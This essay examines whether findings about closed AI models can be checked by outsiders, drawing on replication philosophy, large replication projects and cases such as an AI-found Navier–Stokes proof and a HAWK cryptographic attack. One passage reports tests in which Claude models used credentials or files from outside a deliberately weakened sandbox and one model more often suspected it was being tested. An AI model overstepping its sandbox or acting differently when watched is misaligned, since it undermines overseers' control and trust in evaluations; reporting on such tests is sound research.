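# Findings Only One Laboratory Can Check: Does Research on Closed AI Models Meet Ordinary Standards of Evidence?

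## What an outside check does for a scientific claim

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Its abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers its developer adjusts while training it on text. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models and mostly keep the weights private. Researchers inside and outside those companies publish findings about what the models do, how often they fail and what goes on inside them. Regulators, other scientists and the public rely on these findings, many of which depend on access that few people have.

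In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT produce brief surveys of existing research, with citations, and checked whether the cited sources were real. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invent citations, though some still do. That result does little to confirm or refute the 55%, because the models may have improved or the first count may have been off. Rerunning the prompts on the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 would be a direct check, but OpenAI has since removed that version from ChatGPT and never published its weights, so only OpenAI could do it, if it kept a copy. If the claim had been about the model's internal workings, outsiders could not have tested it even in 2023.

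GPT-3.5 is a closed model, which means its developer does not publish the weights and outsiders can use it only as the developer allows, if at all. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back. Some arrangements give outsiders more access to a closed model than ordinary customers get. An access programme admits chosen outsiders to a closed model, or to closed data, on terms the owner sets. A secure enclave is a controlled computing environment where admitted researchers can work on the model but cannot take its weights away. Either may admit people who are very good at finding mistakes, but the owner still decides who is admitted, which matters most when the finding being tested is the owner's own.

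### Reproduction, replication and the errors they catch

Scientists use "reproduction" and "replication" loosely, and some fields swap them. Here, reproduction means getting the same result from the same data and methods, for instance by rerunning the original code on the original files. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, either by the same method (direct replication) or by a different one (conceptual replication). Either counts as an outside check if the people doing it do not need the original authors' permission.

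Using "the same method" is a strict requirement. Devezer and Buzbas, in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, describe an experiment as having five components: background knowledge, the procedures and instruments used to collect data, a statistical model, the methods of analysis, and the data. An exact replication changes only the data, which are new, and the background knowledge, which now includes the first result. If anything else differs in a way that affects the inference, the replication is not exact.

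Even reproducing a result is difficult with a closed model. *Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) lists the reasons the same request can return different answers: deliberate random sampling, numerical rounding, the routing of requests to different parts of the model, and updates that the developer does not announce. Some models let users turn off the sampling, but not the other sources of variation. Vilhuber concludes that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a company's interface. Running an open-weight model on one's own machine gives more control, though the result still depends on the hardware and software.

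The kinds of check differ in what they can catch.

| What may be wrong | Reproduction | Direct replication | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips in code or arithmetic | Catches them | Often, if the team writes its own code | Often |
| Chance | Misses it: the same data contain the same accident | Catches it, given enough data | Catches it, but a failure may have other causes |
| Systematic error, built into instrument or method | Mostly misses it | Misses it if the instrument and method carry the error over | Catches it, if the new method does not share the error |
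| Selective reporting | Sometimes, if the files include the unreported analyses | Catches it: the effect shrinks or vanishes | Catches it, less cleanly |
| Fabrication | Sometimes, if the data are missing or do not yield the numbers | Catches it, unless the invented result happens to be true | The same |
| An effect that holds only in one set-up | Misses it | Only if the new set-up differs where it matters | Catches it |

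Repeating a test reduces chance error but not systematic error. Suppose a laboratory measures how often a model deceives users, and its grading program overstates the rate by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that single runs of the test vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If b is the systematic error, σ the standard deviation and n the number of independent runs, the expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/n. With 100 runs, that is 25 + 1, which gives a typical error of about 5.1 points. With 10,000 runs, the second term falls to 0.01, but the typical error is still about 5 points. The extra runs make the wrong figure look more certain. Someone using a different grading program would have a chance of noticing the error.

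Replication can expose selective reporting that a reproduction would miss. If a team tries twenty versions of an experiment on an effect that does not exist, and counts as a success any result that chance alone would produce one time in twenty, it can expect about one success. If it publishes only that one, a reproduction will match the published numbers exactly, but a replication on new data will fail nineteen times in twenty. The original team could run that replication itself, but it would also decide whether to report the outcome, and a team that had invented its data would have no reason to run it. An outside checker therefore matters a good deal for detecting both selective reporting and invented data.

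### Whether science requires replication

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that single occurrences nobody can reproduce have no significance for science, because only repetition lets people other than the first observer rule out coincidence. Many reformers of science now believe that repeating experiments sorts true claims from false ones, an idea Devezer and Buzbas trace to Popper.

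The philosopher John Norton, in *Replicability of Experiment*, denies that any general rule of this kind exists, and uses four cases to show that both successful and failed replications sometimes count and sometimes don't. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked a bacterium to stomach ulcers, *The Lancet* could find no reviewer who believed them. A contact named Skirrow repeated the work in another laboratory, got similar results and told the journal, which then printed the paper unaltered. Successful replications of experiments on healing by prayer have not persuaded sceptics, who see no way for prayer to heal. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result and others reported success, but most scientists took the failures as decisive and discounted the successes. When Dayton Miller failed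 to reproduce an experiment that agreed with relativity theory, physicists kept the theory and decided that Miller had not shut out disturbances.

Norton explains the pattern by two kinds of background facts, those about whether the effect could appear at all under the experiment's conditions and those about disturbances that could imitate or hide it. Replication directly addresses only the disturbances. Repeating the experiment unchanged tests for a random slip, while changing the operator, the batch of materials or the laboratory removes the suspicion that the old one caused a disturbance.

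On this view, a finding about a closed model can have value even if nobody has repeated it. But the developer's own test software might still have produced the effect. Researchers would usually check this by running the experiment elsewhere with different software, which they can't do for the inside of a closed model unless the developer makes it possible. Physicists with a single collider have a similar problem and have found other ways to deal with it.

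Matarese and McCoy note in *When "Replicability" is More than Just "Reliability"* that Sabina Leonelli and Stephan Guttinger also hold that a result may not be replicable even if nobody has done bad science. Leonelli points to the variety of research. Nobody can rerun an anthropologist's year in a village, for example, and readers judge such work by how fully the researcher documented it and what the researcher was in a position to see. Jim Bogen, whose case studies Devezer and Buzbas summarise, found that neuroscience and medicine made progress through results that did not reproduce. Devezer and Buzbas add a simulation in which a community of scientists searches for the true model of some process. In many runs the scientists made true discoveries that they could not reproduce, and in others they reached perfect reproducibility without ever finding the truth. We can't learn from a simulation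 how often real science looks like this, but it shows that agreement between repeated experiments does not guarantee a true result, for much the same reason that 10,000 runs did not help with the faulty grading program.

A failed replication can be inconclusive because of a problem the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. Collins studied the dispute over Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found none. To know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether there were waves for it to detect, but they needed a working detector to find that out. Each side could therefore blame the other's equipment, and Collins argued that experiments alone could not settle the dispute. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that scientists can calibrate an instrument on a known signal before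 using it to look for an unknown one. Researchers can do the same with language models by training a known behaviour into a model and checking whether the test detects it, but this requires either the model's weights or the developer's help. Without such a calibration, a developer can always respond to an outsider's conflicting results by saying that the outsider ran the test badly.

### Random error, systematic error and the missing replication

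Even if replication has no single meaning, it may still have a definite purpose. Edouard Machery argues that its only purpose is to check reliability, a view that Matarese and McCoy describe in order to dispute it. Machery borrows the distinction between random and fixed factors from experimental design. A component of an experiment is a random factor if the researchers treat it as a sample from a larger population and mean to generalise to that population. Otherwise, it is a fixed factor. On Machery's account, replicating an experiment means sampling again from the same population. Changing a fixed factor produces an "extension" of the first experiment or a different experiment altogether, and the account eliminates the category of conceptual replication.

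How a test on a newer model bears on an earlier finding depends on what the original paper claimed. If Walters and Wilder made a claim about GPT-3.5, the model was a fixed factor, and a test on a 2026 model extends their work but does not replicate it. If they made a claim about chatbots in general, GPT-3.5 was one draw from a population and the 2026 model is another. Queen and Zou reran 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. These figures matter a great deal if the original papers are read as claims about language models in general, but they do not show that the expired findings were wrong about the models originally tested.

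Matarese and McCoy accept that much depends on how researchers interpret an experiment, but they think Machery has left out half of what replication does. In their account, direct replications assess precision, or how much random error a result contains, while conceptual replications assess accuracy, or whether systematic error is present. Machery thought it strange to compare reliability with validity. Matarese and McCoy answer that experimental uncertainty is a common measure for both, and that scientists use it to decide which experiment to do next.

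Their case is the Hubble constant, the present rate at which the universe expands. One method uses the oldest light in the sky and gives about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is some 3.3 million light years). Another uses exploding stars, whose distances astronomers calibrate with pulsating stars, and gives about 73. More data of the same kind reduced the random error in each figure, which made the disagreement harder to dismiss, but could not show which figure was wrong. To find out, astronomers calibrated the distances with a different type of star and got a value in between. The dispute is still open, but the case supports Matarese and McCoy against Machery on the main point. These are all measurements of one quantity, and calling some of them "extensions" would hide that they check one another.

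Matarese and McCoy ask for some reason to think that an experiment would replicate in both ways if someone tried, but they do not require anyone to carry out a particular replication. They conclude that missing replications are a problem for a science only where there is too little reason to expect success.

Much of the reason to expect a replication to succeed comes from trust. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), John Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. None of them had the time or the skills to do all the work, so each had to accept most of the evidence on the word of the others. Hardwig argued that modern knowledge normally depends on such trust, and that believing a competent colleague's testimony is often more rational than insisting on checking for oneself. A developer asked to justify a closed-model finding can fairly say that science already relies on testimony.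 Replication projects have measured whether this kind of trust gives enough reason for that expectation.

### What happens when outsiders do check

In the best-known attempt, in 2015, a large collaboration of psychologists repeated 100 studies from their field. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* reports that 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant result, one that would be unlikely if there were no effect. Only 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. In a smaller project in experimental economics, 61% of 18 studies replicated. In cancer biology, fewer than half of 50 experiments replicated, according to The New York Times (2026).

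A newer and much larger project, SCORE, covered the social sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The samples were large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one first reported. The replications found a significant result in the original direction for only 151 claims, or 55.1%.

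That figure depends on how success is measured. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Some shrinkage was also to be expected, because they chose only positive results to repeat, and a set of positive results always includes some lucky ones. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined the measures in *Evaluation of replication success* and found that, at the usual sample sizes, one original study and one replication often do not provide enough information to tell whether the replication succeeded. So the 55% is better evidence about the reliability of a literature than about any single claim in it.

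Matarese and McCoy's condition seems right about when missing replications matter, but these results suggest that it is hard to apply. Before 2015, psychologists had the usual reasons to expect replications to succeed, such as peer review, respected journals and significant results. It took replications to show that those reasons were much weaker than they looked. SCORE itself began because a programme manager at DARPA, the American military research agency, hoped that artificial intelligence could predict which studies to trust. As The New York Times recounts, scientists first had to gather far more data on replication. A reader's confidence in an unrepeated study thus depends on repeated studies of the same kind. There are few such studies for claims about the inside of closed models, so by Matarese and McCoy's own test the missing replications matter there, and a reader has reason to trust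 those claims somewhat less.

Their condition also leaves out how the possibility of a check affects authors. An author who knows that a rival could rerun the experiment has a reason to be careful and honest, even if no rival ever does.

The ordinary standard depends on this possibility more than on whether anyone has repeated the study. Most published studies are never replicated, and nobody thinks less of them for it. SCORE drew on 865 researchers and analysed 3,900 papers, and it replicated claims from 164 of them, about 4%. Readers of ordinary science can usually assume that a competent outsider with enough money and patience could try to repeat a study without the authors' permission. Scientists treat exceptions, such as confidential records and rare specimens, as limitations. Walters and Wilder's finding met the standard in 2023, when anyone with a ChatGPT account could have repeated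 the test, and stopped meeting it when OpenAI withdrew the model.

Reproduction takes less work than replication, and in some fields journals have made it routine by requiring authors to deposit their data and code. Xu and Yang (2026) note in *Scaling Reproducibility* that verifying published results on a large scale still takes a lot of work, and they have developed an AI-assisted workflow to automate it. How much a deposit lets others check depends on whether it starts from the raw data or the final dataset. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. Starting from the authors' final dataset, the teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles. Starting from the raw data, they could fully reproduce 28.4%, because they also had to reconstruct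 the cleaning, the exclusions and the construction of variables. Bishop (2026) warns in *Trust in data* that even a perfect reproduction can support a false conclusion if the data are flawed or the analysis does not suit the question.

In economics, outside checks can now cover thousands of articles. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, collected the replication packages (deposited data and code) for articles in the five leading general economics journals. They had a language model rerun the calculations in 4,452 packages and compare the output with the published findings. The model flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices in 3,460 cases (78%).

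A discrepancy here is a mismatch between what the workflow computed from the package and what the article or its online appendix reported. The total puts a mismatch in an appendix on a par with one in the main result, so it does not count wrong conclusions. Nor does every mismatch have to be the economists' fault. Schwartz and colleagues treat successful reproduction partly as a check that the language model has understood the original code, which means that some flags may reflect its misunderstandings. They also describe the work as unfinished, particularly for appendices. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.)

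A different exercise suggests that small faults far outnumber serious ones. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a review that *The Economist* ran with Refine, a firm that verifies research. Refine ran 100 randomly chosen papers, newly accepted by top economics journals, through several AI models and had a person look over the serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, around 42 a paper, but only one paper in ten contained a grave error.

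Schwartz and colleagues downloaded the packages from journal websites and public repositories, so they could also ask questions that the original authors had not. In 1,908 articles, they tested the effect of removing one unit, such as a person or firm, from the data. In 963 of those articles, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Readers could not have discovered this from the printed articles alone, or if they had to rely on the authors to run the test.

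## Which claims about a closed model outsiders can check

Anyone can check a proof that a closed model wrote, because the proof is all they need. Finding out which training documents made that proof possible might take the training data, the training code and enough money to train the model again. Most findings about closed models fall between these extremes, so it makes sense to sort them by the access needed to test them.

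### Six kinds of claim

The examples in this table are hypothetical. All but the first concern fake citations like those that Walters and Wilder counted.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider needs to test it |
|---|---|---|
| An output that people can verify by itself | The model wrote a correct proof | The output |
| Proof that a behaviour can occur | The model can invent a citation | One well-documented instance, or enough access to produce one |
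| A rate measured on a released model | It invents 5% of its citations | The same version, the prompts and the scoring rules |
| A rate measured on an unreleased version | An early version invented twice as many | All of that, plus the developer's permission to run the version |
| A claim about internal mechanisms | A certain pattern of activity inside the model comes before each invented citation | The weights, or an interface that exposes the model's internal activity |
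| A claim about what in training caused a behaviour | It invents citations because its trainers rewarded confident answers | Training data and code, saved intermediate versions, and often new training runs |

Outsiders can check that a proof is correct, but this does not establish that the model wrote it or that nobody helped. One fake citation shows that a model can invent citations, but not how often it does. If the developer has not released the model, outsiders cannot produce even that one example themselves and have to rely on the developer's record of it.

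In practice, outsiders can check a reported rate only if they can still run the version that the developer tested. They therefore cannot check rates measured on retired models, such as Walters and Wilder's 55%, or on unreleased versions.

### Models that change and disappear

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) reach a similar ordering in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* by asking when a researcher can draw sound conclusions from a closed model. They describe three obstacles, which they call the versioning, credit assignment and information restriction problems.

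A model's name may refer to different versions over time. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, OpenAI offered three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the default could change with each release. Some products also adjust to a user's past conversations. Hardware and rounding can change a model's answers too, as Vilhuber noted, but developers rarely disclose these details.

In March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its model for writing computer code, that it would shut off access in three days. Many published experiments had relied on Codex. After researchers protested, OpenAI let them apply to a programme for continued access.

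Later that year, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. On a test of whether a number is prime, performance differed by up to 60% between versions, according to Michaelov and colleagues. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test contained only prime numbers. GPT-4 had nearly always answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, so its score fell sharply mainly because its usual answer had changed. They established this by testing the models on numbers that were not prime, which they could do because OpenAI still offered the models. OpenAI has since retired both of the GPT-3.5 versions in the study.

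The problem of model retirement has not improved much. Customers who use a company's programming interface can often choose a dated version of a model, which gives outsiders some time to test a finding. But in March 2026 Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that let users specify an exact version, committed to keeping old versions available, and gave assurances that users could trust both promises. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later checks possible in principle, though Anthropic would still decide who could carry them out.

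### Products and the models inside them

The credit assignment problem arises because a chatbot contains more than a language model. Its developer may add hidden instructions, web search, filters that block some answers, and a reasoning stage that users do not see. A system with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model without one, so outsiders may learn little about the model from a good arithmetic score. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way at present for outsiders to separate the model's contribution from the rest.

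The information restriction problem is that text output leaves out much of what researchers want to measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. To test whether a model grasps the physical situation in "As a substitute for her pillow, she filled up an old sweater with", a researcher would compare the probabilities of "leaves", an odd but workable stuffing, and "water", an impossible one. The model's most likely word may be neither, in which case the text it produces would not allow the comparison. A doctor using a model for diagnosis would also want to know how probable the second and third candidates were. Asking the model to state the probabilities does not solve the problem, because the figures it writes may not match the ones it computes.

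From these problems, Michaelov and colleagues work out which research goals each type of model can serve.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a thing | Yes | Yes |
| Producing candidate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version is stable | Yes |
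| Comparing models | Only in principle, if researchers also know what else is in each system | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if they also get the missing information | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

They advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever they can. Readers should be sceptical of results from closed models unless the question requires such a model and the study has dealt with the relevant threats. Reviewers should expect a methods section to cover version stability and the other components of the system, and may reject a paper that ignores them. The first item on the accompanying checklist is whether a paper generalises about a model. Researchers who claim only that a system did something once can skip the rest.

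This is good advice for academics who study a product from outside, but it fits developers' own reports less well. A developer knows which version it ran and can switch off the filters and record the internal activity, so the three problems need not undermine its reasoning. Its conclusions may be sound, but readers have little way to tell. Rejecting all such work would discard much of the evidence about the most capable models, which nobody else can study in the same depth. Michaelov and colleagues reply that performance claims without convincing evidence on these points should not be taken at face value. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much to discount such claims.

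Credit assignment also matters less when the claim is about the product. A study of whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice should test the version with all its filters. Michaelov and colleagues accept this for studies of how people interact with deployed systems and of the harms those systems cause.

### Announcements that mix kinds of claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as an ordinary write-up and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The public had no access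 to the model, but the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

Someone who distrusts OpenAI can check the proof on their own computer with Lean. They still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the problem the Clay Institute posed, because Lean checks only that the proof's steps lead to that statement. This requires mathematical knowledge but no help from OpenAI.

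The rest of the announcement is harder to check. OpenAI reports that a group of about 10,000 agents (copies of the model working together) found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. It also reports that the Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Outsiders can check whether these figures are consistent. If 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second, which is a believable speed. But mistaken or invented figures could be just as consistent, and the logs that would show whether they are accurate belong to OpenAI.

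Outsiders also cannot repeat the run. The model was unreleased and still in training, and OpenAI switched to a newer version partway through. The cost of running the internal model is not public, so outsiders can only guess what the run cost. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model.

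The origin of the method is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this, though Scientific American reported that the company's Navier–Stokes solution followed a similar method. According to OpenAI, neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products in their research, and OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from this use helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Outsiders cannot determine whether training on that data contributed to the solution, and by its own account OpenAI has not been able to either.

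Anthropic's announcement about HAWK, six weeks earlier, can be divided in the same way. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that the company found with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack recovers a secret key for HAWK-256, a version set as a challenge, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). A cryptographer with a similar server can generate a key, run the attack and see whether it works.

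*Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discussed the findings a day later, while the model was still unreleased. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme that same day, according to a September report by PostQuantum.com, although they had a strong reason to look for a flaw in the attack first.

The announcement also included a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Nobody can run the attack in full, because it requires an impractical number of specially chosen messages. Cryptographers have to check the mathematics instead, which they can do without Anthropic.

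Outsiders cannot check how much effort the discoveries took. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) gives 60 hours for the HAWK attack and a cost of about $100,000 for each discovery. Those numbers come from Anthropic, as does the account of how much the model did without human direction. Anyone trying to judge how soon other schemes will be broken needs to know how much time and money a model needs to find such a flaw, and the attack itself does not reveal that.

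### A rate with nothing to verify by itself

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, November 2026). A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment meant to contain the model, and Anthropic had deliberately weakened this one for the test.

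A reader cannot verify the 3.1% figure just by looking at it, as they could with a proof or a recovered key. The figure depends on the scenarios Anthropic chose, how it weakened the sandbox, and what it counted as use of an outside file. An outsider with access to the model could build another sandbox and write new scenarios. But if they measured a rate of 10%, the difference might be due to the scenarios, and only someone with Anthropic's original set-up could find out.

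The 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could also be sampling error. If Anthropic ran 1,000 independent scenarios on each model, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 3% would be about 0.8 percentage points, four times the gap. For the gap to reach two standard errors, each model would need roughly 60,000 scenarios. The drop from 39% would be clear with as few as 50. So a reader who trusts the set-up can believe in a large improvement over Mythos 5 without believing that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5.

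It is unclear whether the improvement carries over to real use. Mythos 5.2 produced statements suspecting a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### Public and proprietary systems in First Proof

Mathematicians encountered the difference between verifying an output and measuring an ability in the First Proof project. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so that a model cannot look up the answers. In February 2026 they released ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them.

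The best publicly available models had proved only two of the ten in the organisers' own trials. Companies' internal systems appeared to do much better, and Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* called the gap between public and proprietary efforts unexplained. OpenAI, for instance, first thought that an internal model had probably solved six, then lowered the number to five after other mathematicians examined the proofs. Outsiders could correct the score but could not determine why it was higher than the public models' score. The internal model may have been more capable, or had more computing time or more help from people. The rules did not require participants to show how much their systems had done alone.

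The organisers changed the design for the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran every test themselves and admitted only systems built on models that the public could use on 28 May 2026. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from universities, each made of code that calls public models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without further human input. The organisers removed the systems' names from the 39 solutions, and at least two expert referees graded each one. The organisers then published the solutions, the referees' reports and the logs.

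Together, the four systems earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

It would be tempting to conclude that public models had closed the gap by June. The problems were different, though, and the second round included no proprietary systems, so it offers no direct comparison. Abouzaid and colleagues gained control over the conditions by giving up any measurement of the strongest models. Their result is a rate on released models, with the prompts, scoring and human involvement all open to inspection. Ten problems is a small sample, and a rerun will be possible only while the companies keep those models available. Still, it is much better evidence about what a model can do alone than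 any company's account of its internal system. (Anthropic and OpenAI both gave First Proof unrestricted donations, which the organisers disclose. None of that money pays the editors who decided the grades.)

### What mathematicians have asked for

Many mathematicians object to results from models they cannot use, even when the proofs are correct. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) write in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that understanding a mathematical argument should in principle require "no proprietary knowledge or equipment". The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. In its announcement of the declaration, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the IMA asked what happens when a proof comes from a proprietary model that academic researchers cannot access.

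Read strictly, the principle does not rule out such a proof, because a closed model can produce an argument that people can understand and check without access to the model. The declaration's complaint about publicity is stronger. Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, and people then treat success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning ability. That inference may be hard to verify even when the mathematics is easy to check.

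Even an output that outsiders could check on its own, such as a mathematical result, cannot be checked until the developer publishes it. After OpenAI announced that it had many mathematical results but gave no details, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies.

In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, issued on 29 September 2026, the group AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. It also sets out what they should disclose if they continue. For each result, a company should name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should put the proof in a repository that no AI company controls and, where possible, in a form that a computer can check. When it releases many results together, it should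 explain how it chose the problems and how many problems of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

The number of failures is probably the most useful item on this list. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten proofs and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. If it had tried 100 problems at $2,000 each, each proof would have cost $20,000 with the failures included, and the model's success rate would have been 10%.

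Even so, outsiders cannot check a number just because a company discloses it. A company that follows every recommendation will still be the only one able to count its failures. Letting outsiders use the model would do more, because they could choose their own problems and count the failures themselves. AGMAI seems to agree. In Capucci's (2026) summary, one of its points is that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

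AGMAI exists partly because OpenAI prompted its formation in response to an earlier protest by mathematicians. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that its nine members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. AGMAI's opening request, at least, is one that a company would be unlikely to have written.

### Whether claims about reasoning can be refuted

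Popper held that a statement is scientific only if some observation could refute it. Mossel (2026) goes further than either group, arguing in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that the claim that language models reason fails this test.

A model that produces a seemingly new result may have reasoned its way to it, or it may have retrieved someone's work and rephrased it without credit, which in science amounts to plagiarism. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the training data contained anything close to the result. Outsiders cannot search that data, and even a search could miss the idea if it appeared in another language or formulation. Outsiders also often lack the full transcript, so they cannot tell how much the scientists contributed through their prompts. The model may have changed since the experiment. Without a record of the failed attempts, or of what the same people could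 have done without AI, nobody can say how much the model helped.

Mossel therefore proposes that a discovery should count as scientifically valid evidence of AI reasoning only if its authors publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model with its weights, and the complete transcript. No major commercial model meets the data requirement. IBM's Granite models come close, since IBM has released everything except the transcript, which researchers can record themselves.

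The argument confuses being refutable in principle with being refutable by outsiders. Popper's criterion requires only the first. The claim that a proof was not in a model's training data meets that criterion, because the developer could refute it by finding the proof there. Mossel shows that outsiders often cannot run this test. That is a serious complaint for readers deciding what to believe, but it applies to some claims much more than others.

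Keeping a model closed hardly affects whether outsiders can check that its output is correct. They can check the Navier–Stokes proof without the training data, and the proof would be just as valid if the model had copied every line. Mossel's four requirements are sensible for a claim about how the model found the proof, but excessive for the proof itself.

Claims about behaviour are also easier to refute than Mossel allows. In some of his own examples, critics challenged such claims without needing the training data. High scores on a set of school mathematics problems had seemed to show that models could reason, but the models did worse when researchers changed the names and numbers, which suggested that they had partly relied on familiar patterns. Google DeepMind also reported that its AlphaTensor system had discovered new ways to multiply matrices, and outsiders found some of them by standard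 search methods.

First Proof avoids part of this difficulty by using problems whose solutions were unpublished. Three of the four systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that its author had published for a related problem, and several solutions copied that author's wording and labels without citing him. Mossel warns of exactly this, and the referees caught it by comparing the solutions with the published paper. On another problem, about random processes, one system found a correct argument that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. That argument could still have come from an unknown source, but Abouzaid and colleagues have published the logs, so anyone who suspects this can see which argument to look for.

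Mossel's objection still applies fully to claims about what in training produced a result, including the claim that a particular person's work contributed nothing to it. An outsider can refute the claim that a proof is new by finding an earlier version, but searching the public literature and finding nothing shows much less, because the developer may have trained on material that was never public. Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, for example, were never public.

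## How sciences with only one instrument check their results

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any other machine, so nobody can repeat its experiments on a different collider of the same power. Physicists still trust most of its results. Junk and Lyons (2021), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, explain what the field does instead of having outsiders repeat an experiment. They are particle physicists who think well of their field, but they also report several of its embarrassments.

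### Safeguards at the Large Hadron Collider

The collider has more than one detector. The two that search most widely for new particles, ATLAS and CMS, sit at different points on the same ring, and each belongs to a separate collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists. The detectors receive the same beams but record different collisions with different technology, so a fault in one's electronics is unlikely to appear in the other's. The collaborations are also rivals. In 2012 they announced the discovery of the Higgs boson at the same time, each with its own data. But both depend on one accelerator, and Junk and Lyons warn that even separate experiments often share sources of systematic error.

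Before a team searching for a particle looks at its data, it calculates the experiment's expected sensitivity by working out what results the experiment would usually give if the particle exists and if it doesn't. If the real result looks like neither, something has probably gone wrong. If a sensitive experiment finds nothing, that result is worth publishing, so fewer null results go unreported.

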